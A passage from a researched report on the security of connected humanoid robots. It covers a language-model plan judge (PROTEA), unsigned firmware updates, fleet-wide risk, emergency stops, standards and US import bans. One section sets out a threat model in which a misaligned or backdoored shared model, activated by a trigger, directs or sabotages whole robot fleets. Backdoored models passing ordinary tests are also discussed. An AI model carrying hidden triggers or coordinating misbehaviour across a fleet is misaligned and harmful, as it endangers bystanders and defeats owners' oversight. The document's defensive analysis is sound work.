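The Binghamton group also built a defence that looks for harmful plans, whatever caused them. In *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026), a program removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room, and a second language model judges the next action. If the model approves the action, the program updates its record of where everything is and moves on.

This record helps when each step looks harmless on its own. For example, a robot might put medicine in a cardboard box and later throw the box away, and a judge that sees only the last action would have no basis for flagging it.

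The researchers took 750 safe household plans from a simulator and made harmful versions of them by inserting 91 kinds of dangerous behaviour. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler method in which the same judge reads the whole plan once. "Caught" is the share of harmful plans detected, and "correct alarms" is the share of alarms that were justified.

| Judge | Caught, whole plan | Correct alarms, whole plan | Caught, PROTEA | Correct alarms, PROTEA |
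|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 96.3% | 85.6% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 92.9% | 94.6% | 68.9% |

With these three judges, PROTEA caught about as many harmful plans as the simpler method and raised many more false alarms, for example when a robot walked towards a bin or threw away a clean towel. PROTEA helped three other models, two of which had caught only about half of the harmful plans when they read each plan once. A maker with a capable judge would do better with the simpler method.

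False alarms would be a larger problem in a home, where attacks are rare. If the test contained equal numbers of safe and harmful plans, Grok-3-mini with PROTEA wrongly stopped about 43% of the safe ones. At that rate, in a home where one plan in 1,000 was harmful, only about one alarm in 450 would be justified. With the simpler method, about one in 77 would be justified, which is still poor.

These figures don't measure how well PROTEA stops MuTRAP, because the researchers wrote the harmful behaviours rather than generating them with a backdoored model. They ran one harmful plan on a real robot, which threw away a medicine container, but they report no detection rate outside the simulator.

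### Who can install an update

An over-the-air update can replace any of this software, including the models. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot safety, puts updates and shared models in the top layer of a four-layer system because both connect whole fleets.

In a well-designed system, the maker signs each software update with a secret key, and the robot checks the signature with a matching public key before installing the update. The public key can only check signatures, so someone who copies it from a robot cannot sign an update. Whoever controls the secret key can change the behaviour of every robot that accepts updates signed with it.

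Unitree's updates lacked this protection when Andreas Makris, one of UniPwn's discoverers, published a flaw in them in February 2026. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) explains that Unitree encrypted its updates with a key that anyone can work out from information in the robot's software. The same key encrypts and decrypts the files, so a stranger can alter an update and the robot will accept it as genuine. AHA! recommends signing the updates.

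The group did not warn Unitree first, citing the company's past hostility. That reason was rather out of date, because Unitree had opened its response centre three months earlier and had answered Laflamme's report within a day.

AHA! and NVD both report that the flaw appears to affect all of Unitree's current robots, but NVD's product list includes only versions of the Go1 and Go2. The G1 is probably vulnerable because the robots share a codebase, though neither organisation describes testing one.

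An attacker still has to get the altered update onto the robot, and AHA! knew of no public way to do this without the owner noticing. VicOne claims that an attacker could deliver one silently through Unitree's own update channel, but that goes beyond this evidence. Such an attack would become realistic if someone broke into the update server. The intruder would not have to steal a signing key, because the updates are not signed.

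Signatures prove who approved an update, but not that its contents are safe. In March 2026, according to VicOne, a group called TeamPCP compromised several widely used programming tools within days. One was LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used it in their Purdue robot, though nothing suggests that the robot received a tampered copy. The tampered packages were online for about three hours, and people discovered the campaign only because the malicious code crashed. A company that built an update during those hours could have unknowingly signed malicious code.

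### Could someone direct a whole fleet?

If robots share models and updates, a single actor might be able to direct thousands of them. That actor could be the maker, a government with legal power over the maker, an intruder, or a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument depends on several premises, some of which have stronger evidence than others.

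| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Many robots take software, instructions or a model from one source | Shown, for example at Unitree and Energize Lab |
| The actor can control that source | True of makers by design. Researchers reached whole fleets through the cloud at DJI and Energize Lab. No known case of a stolen humanoid signing key, a government order to misuse one, or a misaligned model in control of a fleet |
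| The robots accept harmful changes | Partly shown. Unitree's robots accept altered updates, but an attacker has to deliver them |
| The changes produce the intended movements in many different places | Shown only on single robots |
| Owners cannot stop the robots in time | Not tested |

The maker has the easiest technical route but a strong reason not to use it, because customers would stop buying its robots once they found out. A government might care less about sales and could order the company to keep quiet. An intruder would have to learn how the robot moves. Darknavy's team needed two weeks to alter the G1's motion software just to make the robot punch a dummy in a known position.

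A misaligned model could cause harm without anyone sending a command. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike to similar situations, so they could misbehave in the same way without communicating. However, robots in a laboratory and a theme park face different situations, and the rest of the control stack limits what the model can make them do. The backdoor experiments show that a model with harmful behaviour can pass ordinary tests. Researchers put that behaviour there deliberately, so the experiments are weak evidence that a model would develop harmful aims by itself.

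To activate thousands of robots at once, an attacker who has poisoned their shared model still needs a way to get the trigger to all of them. A trigger word spoken in one kitchen activates only the robots that hear it.

Disabling a fleet is much easier than directing it. AHA! warns that altered firmware could permanently destroy a robot, and an attacker could do this without knowing anything about the room the robot is in. Sabotage through a bad update is therefore the most plausible attack on a fleet in the near future.

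### Ten thousand robots and one flaw

Suppose a country has 10,000 robots, and each has a 1% chance of compromise in a given year. If the failures are independent, the average number of compromised robots is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is:

√(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 10

Almost every year would bring between 70 and 130 compromised robots, or about two a week. Repair services could plan for that.

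Now suppose that all 10,000 robots share one flaw, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone exploits it on all of them. The average is still 100 compromised robots a year, but in about 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the other year all 10,000 are compromised. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such event is about 10%.

Real fleets fall between these extremes, because some robots are switched off, isolated from the internet or on a different software version. The correlation ρ measures how strongly the failure of one robot goes with the failure of another, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for failures that always coincide. With *N* robots and a chance *p* for each, the standard deviation is:

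√(N × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Average compromised per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

A correlation of only 0.01 makes the standard deviation ten times as large. A safety estimate based on the failure rate of single robots would not include this increase, because the average is the same in every row.

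### The case for sharing

The best argument for shared software is that it should have fewer flaws. If 20 makers each wrote their own update system, 20 teams would have to get the cryptography right, and outside researchers would have to examine 20 programs. If the makers shared one system, researchers could concentrate on it, and a single repair could protect everyone.

Universal Robots, the Danish company that made the arm in the Binghamton demonstrations, controls its industrial arms with software called PolyScope 5. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking* reports a critical flaw in that software. The flaw put whole fleets at risk because they run the same software, but this also meant the company could fix it with one patch.

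However, flaws in widely used software are not always fixed quickly. Nearly 24,000 developers had bookmarked LeRobot on the code-sharing site GitHub, and two researchers found its flaw independently, yet at least four months passed between the first report and a fix. Attackers could also have found the flaw during that time. Each company that has copied shared code into its own product also has to install the fix there.

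How much safer shared software has to be to justify sharing it depends on how harm grows with the number of compromised robots. If a hundred compromised robots do a hundred times as much harm as one, the two arrangements in the example are equally bad, and sharing is better if it reduces the 1% risk at all. If harm instead grows with the square of the number, because hospitals and repair services become overwhelmed, the yearly chance of the shared failure would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% to match independent failures. Better testing might achieve that for a small program that checks signatures, but this seems much less likely for a language model, since nobody can yet test one thoroughly for hidden triggers.

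Makers can keep many of the benefits of sharing if their robots run the same code but don't share secrets such as signing keys. If a fleet of 10,000 robots had a separate signing key for each group of 1,000, a thief who stole one key could alter only 1,000 robots. Separate keys would help much less if the maker stored them all on the same server, and they would not stop a faulty update that the maker signed for every group.

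## Technical limits on remote access

A robot needs several defences because each stops only some attacks. Separate signing keys, for example, do not protect against a stranger who gets in through Bluetooth or the maker's cloud. Most defences also require the owner to give up something, such as a convenient feature or the freedom to change the software.

### Keys, start-up and updates

If each robot has its own login key, as each G1 did by 2026, a stolen key works on only one robot. The maker has to create the keys in the factory, store each where ordinary programs can't read it, and issue a new one whenever a repairer replaces the main board.

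A separate key is of little use unless the maker also controls who can obtain it and what it permits, as the cloud flaws at Unitree and SharkNinja showed.

Verified start-up protects a robot's software from tampering. When the robot starts, a small program built into the processor checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. An intruder who had planted a hidden program, as UniPwn allowed, would lose it at the next restart.

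GCVE's *CVE-2020-10278* reports that the computer in transport robots from the Danish maker MiR had no password on its start-up settings, so someone on site could start it from a different operating system. A password would have protected the settings, and verified start-up would also have rejected the other operating system.

Signed updates extend the same check to new software. The robot also has to reject old releases, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine version with a known flaw. This also stops owners from going back to an earlier version when an update breaks their own programs. If the maker goes bankrupt, nobody may be able to sign fixes. A maker can reduce both problems by letting owners register their own signing keys, but that gives attackers more keys to steal.

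Neither check would have prevented UniPwn or UniBLEed, because the faults were in Unitree's genuine software. An intruder who gets in after start-up keeps control until the next restart and can then attack again.

### Limits inside the robot

The DDS messaging standard has a security extension that gives each program a certificate and a list of the messages it may send and read. With the extension switched on, the Go2 robot dog would have ignored the messages that gave Laflamme root access.

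Someone has to write and maintain a list of permissions for every program, and a missing permission can make a robot fail in ways that are hard to trace. Encryption also takes processing time, which matters in control loops with a deadline of a few milliseconds. A maker could authenticate motor commands without encrypting them, and encrypt only sound and video. Even with these protections, an attacker who hijacks a program can send whatever that program is allowed to send.

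Least privilege means giving each program only the files, devices and commands it needs. Xakep explains that the G1's chat software runs on the locomotion computer, which also controls the camera, speaker and motors, so a file-upload flaw in the chat software exposed the whole robot.

A safer design would run the chat software on a separate computer, connected to the motion computer by a link that carries only a short list of commands. The extra computer would add weight, cost and power use. Attackers could still abuse the permitted commands, which the checks between the language model and the motors are meant to catch.

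### Cutting connections

An owner can put the robot on a separate network, behind a firewall that blocks any incoming or outgoing traffic the owner has not specifically allowed. CIIRC calls this the most reasonable choice for most organisations. The firewall stops strangers on the office Wi-Fi from reaching the robot, and stops a hijacked robot from reaching other office devices such as printers. It also blocks telemetry, which a G1 owner can't easily switch off on the robot itself.

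However, a firewall can only block traffic that passes through it. The G1 also runs its own Wi-Fi access point (Laskov, 2026, *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots*), which UniBLEed's file-upload attack uses. The firewall doesn't cover Bluetooth or the handheld controller's radio either.

Running a robot with no internet connection gives the best protection against leaks to the maker. The Japanese company Donut Robotics presented a prototype chip for offline operation on 2 December 2026, according to HeadTopics' *「ヒューマノイドのハッキングはWebよりもシャレにならない」 日本のロボットベンチャーがわざわざ独自チップを作った理由*. The chip is meant to interpret images and language on the robot, while a conventional graphics processor handles posture. A robot with this chip could also keep making decisions when its connection fails.

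Offline robots can still be attacked from nearby, as the GEEKCon demonstration showed. Flaws also last longer on a machine that never downloads updates.

A physical switch for the camera, microphone or radio breaks the electrical circuit, so an intruder with root access can't turn the part back on. A button that only signals the software to stop recording doesn't give this protection. The two can look the same from outside, so an owner may need a technician to check the wiring.

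The switches also disable useful functions. A robot without its camera can't find a cup, and one without its microphones can't hear someone shout "stop". The radio switch may disable a wireless emergency stop. A G1 should still balance with its camera off, because balance depends on joint and tilt sensors. However, its lidar could still map the room.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

An emergency stop should work even when an intruder controls the main computer. On most factory robots, a button can cut the power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm in place. A two-legged robot needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall.

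Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some humanoids now approach 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms). The makers it asked knew of nobody whom a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed. The energy that a fall releases is:

E = m × g × h

Here *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and *h* is how far its centre of mass drops. If a 35-kilogram G1 falls and its centre of mass drops 0.6 metres, the fall releases about 206 joules, as much as a 20-kilogram sack falling from just over a metre. An 80-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases 628 joules, as much as the same sack falling from 3.2 metres. If the legs go limp, either fall could take as little as 0.4 seconds, which leaves a bystander almost no time to move.

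The German company Neura Robotics has designed its 80-kilogram humanoid, 4NE1, to fall more safely. Its founder, David Reger, told Mint that when a joint fails, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. This should protect someone standing a metre away better than someone holding the robot's hand.

A controlled collapse still needs working motors and software. If that software runs on the main computer, an intruder could switch it off. A stop that survives a break-in could work like this:

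1. A button on the body connects directly to a small safety controller, which has no network connection.
2. The controller disconnects the main computer from the motors.
3. It runs one fixed routine that lowers the robot into a crouch or onto its knees.
4. It cuts the power once the robot is down, or after a few seconds if the routine fails.

Boston Dynamics uses a similar sequence in Spot. Its developer documentation describes one stop that cuts motor power immediately and another that lets the robot settle on the ground first. A four-legged robot can settle much more easily than a humanoid because it is lower and has a wider base.

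A separate safety controller is useful only if an intruder can't change its settings. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020) records a safety controller from the German company SICK that kept its default password, which let an attacker disable a robot's safety features.

An emergency stop can also create a risk if strangers can trigger it. The open control page on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 included a stop, and using it might make the robot fall on stairs. A wireless stop therefore needs a login, but anyone should be able to use a stop button on the robot's body. The maker also has to choose what the robot does when it loses the wireless signal. If it stops, anyone with a radio jammer can stop it. If it keeps going, a jammer can disable the wireless emergency stop.

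Some companies reduce the danger of a robot falling when it loses power. Dexmate puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics, so the robot stays upright without power but can't climb stairs. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

Feng and colleagues suggest measuring recovery by deliberately causing faults and recording how often the fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes. If a robot made 300 emergency stops without a harmful fall, its failure rate would probably be below 1%, but only in the conditions tested, so the trials would have to include turning, carrying a load and walking downstairs.

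### What the standards cover

ISO, the international standards organisation, is writing a safety standard for this kind of machine, ISO 25785-1. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026 it was a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies comment on the text. Mint reports that the panel expects to publish it by mid-2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that work on a European version began in January 2026.

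The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover robots in homes, shops and theme parks, where people are most likely to meet them. It will also exclude robots whose speed and direction an operator entirely controls, so it might not cover a remotely steered humanoid even in a factory. A second part, on installing such robots for particular jobs, will follow.

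The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, added cybersecurity requirements, but only where security affects safety. They probably do not cover a flaw that lets a stranger watch through the camera without moving the robot. According to ISO (2025), Part 1 of the standard does not apply to consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, or police and military robots.

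Home robots come under a different standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. ISO (2024) lists a revision that covers service robots in personal and commercial settings. The revision was planned for 22 March 2026 but was still unpublished in April.

Another new standard, described by Jin (2026) in *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов*, tests how well legged robots handle stairs, slopes and obstacles. The results are useful to buyers, but a robot could perform perfectly on these tests while under an intruder's control. Sárosi (2025) similarly found, in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, that most of the 121 studies reviewed dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

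A maker of home humanoids can therefore follow its product's safety standard and still have no detailed rules on remote access to humanoids. It can borrow from IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, on which CIIRC bases its network advice.

### How makers handle flaws

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a database of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

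| Finding | Records |
|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 (79.1%) |
| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 (0.7%) |
| Robot flaws exploitable over a network with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 (65.5%) |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 (49.8%) |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 (31.8%) |

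Most of the 229 records outside the first two rows probably require the attacker to already have a login or a program on the machine. "Over a network" also includes local networks, so the figures do not mean that strangers can attack most robots from another country.

For AI software, 90% of records have a confirmed fix, compared with 49.8% for robots. Part of the gap is probably because outsiders can see fixes to AI software more easily. Much AI software is open source, so anyone can look up a repair, while a robot maker may fix a flaw in closed firmware without announcing it. The 49.8% is therefore a minimum. If makers had fixed half of the other 128 flaws unannounced, the true share would be about 75%, still well below 90%.

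The security company VicOne helped build the database, and researchers from its LAB R7 run the community's event, Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells robot security, so it benefits when robots look dangerous. That is a reason for caution about the 81 safety judgements in particular, since the other figures depend less on opinion.

#### Why a count of flaws is a poor ranking

The number of published flaws in a maker's robots depends on three things:

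published flaws = existing flaws × share found × share published

Suppose one maker's robots have 100 flaws, and researchers find 40 of them and the maker publishes all 40. A second maker's robots have four times as many flaws, but few people look for them, so researchers find only 5% of the 400, or 20, and only 10 of those become public.

AI tools make the share of vulnerabilities found vary even more. invidis' *Found, but not fixed* (2026) reports that the router maker Fritz! used AI models to search its own operating system for vulnerabilities and got about 5,000 findings, many of which may not be real. In a separate comparison, three AI models agreed on only one of 121 results. A maker that publishes the results of such a search will look less secure than one that never searches.

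According to TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'*, Advantech had the most critical flaws among the water equipment suppliers in one investigation, but none of these was on the US government's list of flaws that attackers had used. Unitronics had only two relevant advisories, yet attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers by exploiting default or missing passwords.

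#### Better evidence

How quickly a maker repairs a flaw is a better guide to its future behaviour. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* gives makers 90 days to repair a flaw before it is published. By that standard, Unitree was too slow with UniPwn, which was still unrepaired after 129 days, but repaired the cloud part of UniBLEed in time. SharkNinja did not repair the flaws in its vacuums within 90 days. No fix has been publicly reported for either set of flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60.

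Owners also have to install the software fix. Germany's cybersecurity agency recently measured eight days between a flaw's publication and its exploitation, invidis reports. If half of the owners who haven't yet updated do so in each 30-day period, 83% would still be exposed on the eighth day. The eight-day figure is for software in general, and attackers may take longer to learn how a robot works, but installing fixes automatically or making them in the cloud would clearly help.

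Makers also differ in how much they explain about remote access. Boston Dynamics' documentation for Spot describes how programs log in, how one program at a time holds control of the robot, and what happens when that program loses contact. A customer can test the response to lost contact by disconnecting the program and timing how long Spot takes to sit down. Unitree publishes hardware diagrams and programming interfaces, but most of what outsiders know about the G1's keys and login checks comes from researchers who took the robot apart.

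Publishing a robot's design doesn't prove that its software follows the design, and attackers can read it too. But attackers can also learn the design by taking a robot apart, which few customers can do, so publication helps customers more. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* (2026) advises buyers to ask what telemetry a robot collects, where that data goes and how updates work, and to count an evasive answer against the maker. It also recommends having a plan to remove every robot quickly after a break-in. Recorded Future sells security information and repeats the unconfirmed claim that the G1 sends out sound and video, but this advice doesn't depend on that claim.

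### A laboratory with one G1

A university laboratory with one G1 EDU may want updates and voice control without letting outsiders in. CIIRC recommends treating the G1 as an untrusted machine in its own network zone, with a firewall, no direct internet access and a local computer for speech and language models. The laboratory should also record the robot's traffic from its first start-up, so it can recognise unusual connections later.

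| Function | On the isolated network | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing and walking with the handheld controller | Works | Needs no internet |
| The laboratory's own programs | Work | They send messages straight to the motion service |
| Mapping with the lidar | Works | The operator only has to be on the same local network |
| Temperatures, alarms and calibration in the app | Probably work | The phone has to join the network, and logging in may need the internet |
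| Live video in the app | Uncertain | A direct link is possible, but Unitree's cloud normally helps set it up |
| Unitree's voice assistant | Stops | It needs an outside language model |
| Fault reports to Unitree | Stop | The firewall blocks them |
| Updates | Stop, except when staff allow them | They come from Unitree's servers |

The laboratory can build its own voice control. A language model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about four gigabytes, so it fits on an ordinary graphics card. The system would work in four steps:

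1. A staff member holds down a button on a headset and speaks. The button keeps other people in the room from giving orders.
2. A speech recogniser on the local computer turns the words into text.
3. The language model chooses one action from a fixed list, such as "walk to the bench" or "wave".
4. A small program checks the action and its speed limit, then sends it to the G1's motion service.

The word "stop" should bypass the language model. An assistant that runs locally would be less capable at conversation than ChatGPT, and someone would have to maintain it, but what people say would stay in the laboratory. Restricting the robot to a fixed list of commands would also limit what a prompt injection could do.

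Updates are harder to isolate because the connection that delivers them also carries fault reports. Staff can open the firewall to Unitree's update service for half an hour, install the new version, close the firewall and compare the robot's traffic with the earlier recording. About six fault reports would probably leave during that time, totalling less than 30 kilobytes. The laboratory can't confirm that an update is genuine unless Unitree has begun to sign its updates. It should still install version 1.5.5.0 or later, because the known flaws in older firmware are a greater danger than a tampered update, and nobody has shown a practical way to deliver one.

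CIIRC also considers replacing parts of the firmware, which could remove the telemetry permanently. This voids the warranty, and the owner loses the official app, updates and some maintenance functions. For a single robot, it would take far more work than setting up a firewall.

Someone in the corridor could still try to connect through the G1's own access point, its Bluetooth or the handheld controller's radio. Staff can turn off Bluetooth after set-up and change the access point's password if the firmware allows it. They can't fix the controller's radio link, so they should keep the robot switched off when nobody is in the room. During tests, they can hang the robot from an overhead frame with a slack strap so that they can safely stop it by cutting the power.

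## Laws on robots that can be reached remotely

Governments can decide which robots go on sale. Since July 2026, the United States has restricted new robots based on where companies build them. The European Union instead sets security requirements for most connected products, whatever country they come from.

### The American ban on new foreign robots

In the United States, most electronic devices need an authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC also keeps a Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security, and nothing on it can get a new authorisation. The list first covered equipment from named companies such as Huawei. In December 2025 the FCC started to add whole categories of foreign products, first drones and then routers. It added power inverters and "advanced robotic devices" on 28 July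 2026.

The FCC cannot change the list on its own initiative, according to a fact sheet from the FCC (2026). It acted on a National Security Determination that it had received the day before from a group of agencies convened by the White House. The public notice from the FCC (2026) quotes two grounds: that dependence on foreign robots makes American supply chains vulnerable, and that attackers could manipulate the robots' data and movements through their network connections, which threatens critical infrastructure and people's safety.

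The agencies cited three cases, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The cases match Azdoufal's access to thousands of DJI vacuums, the UniPwn attack on Unitree's robots, and the tunnel in Unitree's Go1 robot dog. All three flaws were serious, but outside researchers found them, and there is no public evidence that the Chinese government used any of them.

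Steptoe, an American law firm, sets out the full definition. The ban covers a mobile machine that meets all of these conditions:

- It can move or navigate on the ground.
- It operates at a distance from a person, on commands or in response to its sensors.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station.
- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, data collection or remote commands.

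The definition leaves out cars, trains, drones, underwater vehicles, medical devices and robot arms fixed in one place. It includes every humanoid described so far, as well as most robot vacuums and lawn mowers. Stacey Higginbotham of Consumer Reports adds toys that can move around. The palm-sized Eiliko probably weighs too little to count, although its maker's servers exposed millions of conversations.

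### What makes a robot foreign

The FCC borrowed its test from the Buy American rules for government purchasing. A robot is "foreign-produced" unless its maker builds it in the United States and American parts make up more than 65% of the cost of all its parts:

D / (D + F) > 0.65

Here *D* is the cost of the domestic parts and *F* is the cost of the foreign ones, including those from allied countries. Suppose a company in California assembles a humanoid from $12,000 of parts, of which $7,000 are American. The domestic share is 58%, so the robot counts as foreign. To count as domestic, it would need more than $7,800 of American parts now and more than $9,000 from 2029, when the threshold rises to 75%. (K&L Gates gives 70% for 2029, but Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* cites the regulation for 75%.)

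Lawyers disagree about whether the ban exempts robots sold off the shelf. The purchasing rules waive the test on parts for products that anyone can buy this way, and Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* applies the waiver to robots. If that reading is right, a company could assemble a robot in Texas entirely from Chinese parts, sell it in ordinary shops and avoid the ban. Alden's *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots* argues that the waiver covers only government purchases and does not belong in a rule about imports and sales. Alden, who works for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, wants the FCC to settle the question.

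Under either reading, the test ignores who wrote the software. Sidley notes that the definition of a robot mentions AI models, but whether the ban applies depends only on the hardware. A robot built in Ohio from American parts would count as domestic even if a company in Hangzhou wrote its software, ran its cloud and sent its updates. Researchers have mostly demonstrated remote access through software and servers, so the test measures the wrong thing for preventing such access. It is much better suited to addressing the other reason for the ban, dependence on foreign factories.

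### Conditional approval

A maker of foreign robots can ask the Department of War, the Pentagon's name since 2025, for conditional approval. Applications are due by 1 January 2028. According to Steptoe, the maker has to name its directors and everyone who owns at least 5% of it, list the country of origin of the software and every part, and say who is responsible for updates. It also has to present a dated plan for moving production to the United States, including how many people it will hire.

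The department considers national security risks as well as the factory plan, and the questions about ownership and updates are relevant to remote access. But Steptoe's list of what an application must contain does not include a security test, an independent audit or a record of how quickly the maker fixes flaws. The department may ask for these privately. Under the published requirements, a company with poor cloud security and a convincing plan for a US factory could have a better chance of approval than a company with good security and no such plan.

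The FCC gave the first approvals to the Swedish lawn-mower maker Husqvarna on 9 September and the Indian warehouse-robot maker ANSCER on 18 September (Steptoe, *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers*). Each approval lasts as long as the company keeps to its factory plan and passes renewed checks. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more by 26 October, four for American companies and one for a South Korean company. The FCC cleared more robots around the start of November, according to Mathur-Ashton's *FCC Clears More Drones, Inverters, Robots From Covered List* (2026).

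None of the seven companies that Steptoe names is Chinese. This fits a Reuters report from the day of the ban, printed in The Straits Times as *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, which predicted that the FCC would exempt many suppliers from outside China. Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese parts is very unlikely to win approval. The ban formally applies to every country, but it increasingly works like a ban on Chinese robots, while other suppliers can apply for approval.

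### Robots already on sale

The ban applies only to new models. Owners can keep their robots, shops can still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised, and the ban does not restrict what federal agencies buy. Alden confirms that the Unitree G1 remains on sale. An American university could therefore still order a new G1 with the same radio controller that Darknavy's team hijacked.

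Unitree can fix that flaw only in its next generation of hardware, which would be a new model. Under the ban, it can keep selling the flawed robot in the United States, but it can't sell a new model there without an approval it is unlikely to get.

Changing the hardware of the existing G1 would also need special permission. The FCC gave its first such permission for robots on 22 October, according to The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026). The permission lets the chip maker Intel alter transport vehicles in its own factories for one year. The FCC kept the changes confidential, so other companies can't tell which changes it would accept.

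Under rules that took effect in December 2025, a maker can't modify a product on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorised it earlier. Sidley notes that without an exception, robots on the list could not have received even a minor security patch. On the day of the ban, the FCC therefore waived the rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that protect consumers.

The waiver is sensible, because anyone who learns of a flaw in an unpatched robot can exploit it. It also lets Unitree keep replacing the software on every G1 in the country. If the government believes that Unitree might abuse this access, the waiver does not remove that risk. If the waiver lapses in 2029, the robots will gradually accumulate known flaws that nobody is allowed to fix.

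The FCC could go further and withdraw existing authorisations. It has proposed to stop imports of "military-grade" foreign drones that it previously approved, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and could use that proposal as a model for robots. No such step against robots had become public by November.

A single company or university can also import up to 4,000 units of each new foreign model for testing and development. That is almost three quarters of the about 5,500 humanoids Unitree delivered worldwide in 2025. The FCC has proposed cutting the allowance to 40, which would still be enough for most laboratories but not for a company that wants a robot in every branch office.

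On 28 October, President Trump also issued a proclamation on trade in robots and industrial machinery. Steptoe's *Robotics Proclamation Adds Urgency To FCC Conditional Approval Planning* (2026) explains that the proclamation orders negotiations first and leaves tariffs or quotas for later. A tariff would raise the price of a robot but would not change who can access it remotely.

### Unitree and the US military

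On 8 June 2026 the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of companies that it says support the Chinese military. The list now has 188 names, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models run in many robots (Stan, 2026, *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree to its Chinese military companies*). The Pentagon called Unitree a "contributor to the Chinese defence industrial base" (Reuters, in NDTV's *How China Leveraged US Funding To Turn Robot Dogs Into $9 Billion*). Chinese state television has shown an armed Unitree robot in an exercise with soldiers. Unitree says its robots are for civilian use.

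The listing bars Unitree from contracts with the department, but it is not a sanction, and private buyers can ignore it. It is also not a finding about security, since whether a company sells to an army doesn't determine how well it protects its customers' robots and its own servers.

Other listed companies have gone to court. The Indian Express' *Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* reports that Xiaomi won its removal in 2021, and that Alibaba and the memory-chip maker CXMT both sued in 2026. Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit* reports that in August an appeals court partly reversed a Pentagon victory over a drone maker because the department had not publicly explained its decision. These cases suggest that a listed company can win if the Pentagon explains itself poorly, but they are little help in judging the strength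 of the Pentagon's evidence against Unitree.

Congress has been working on the gap that the FCC left for government purchases. Three bills deal with it or with related imports, and two of them share a name:

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act on military purchases | Stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, including China | Passed the House on 22 July 2026 as section 163 of the yearly defence bill |
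| GUARD Act on imports | Make security agencies review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and elsewhere | Introduced in the House in June 2026 |
| American Security Robotics Act | Stop federal agencies from buying or operating most Chinese humanoids | Introduced in the Senate |

According to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Robotics Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026), the first bill would probably change little because other rules already limit what the Pentagon can buy. The bill exempts industrial robots permanently installed in controlled factories. The second, reported on by The Washington Times (2026), has sponsors from both parties. The third, discussed in the Fox News opinion piece *Could the next Chinese threat walk into your kitchen*, would affect the government most because it also covers robots that agencies already own.

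### The case for judging robots by origin

The best argument for the ban is that a Chinese robot maker with honest engineers and an excellent security team might still have to obey its government. Robert Little, a robotics adviser, says in *Experts react to FCC limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026) that the administration sees the Chinese government's authority over all of the companies as the risk, so it did not single any out.

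Chinese law gives this argument some support. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with intelligence work and to keep secret what they learn about it. Rules from 2021 require makers to report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The ministry can therefore know about a flaw in a robot long before the robot's owners do.

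China's foreign ministry said in 2023, during the dispute over TikTok, that the government had never asked companies to hand over data from abroad in breach of local law and never would. Such an order would be secret, so outsiders can't verify the ministry's statement and would also find it hard to prove the accusation. Nobody has published an order to misuse a robot.

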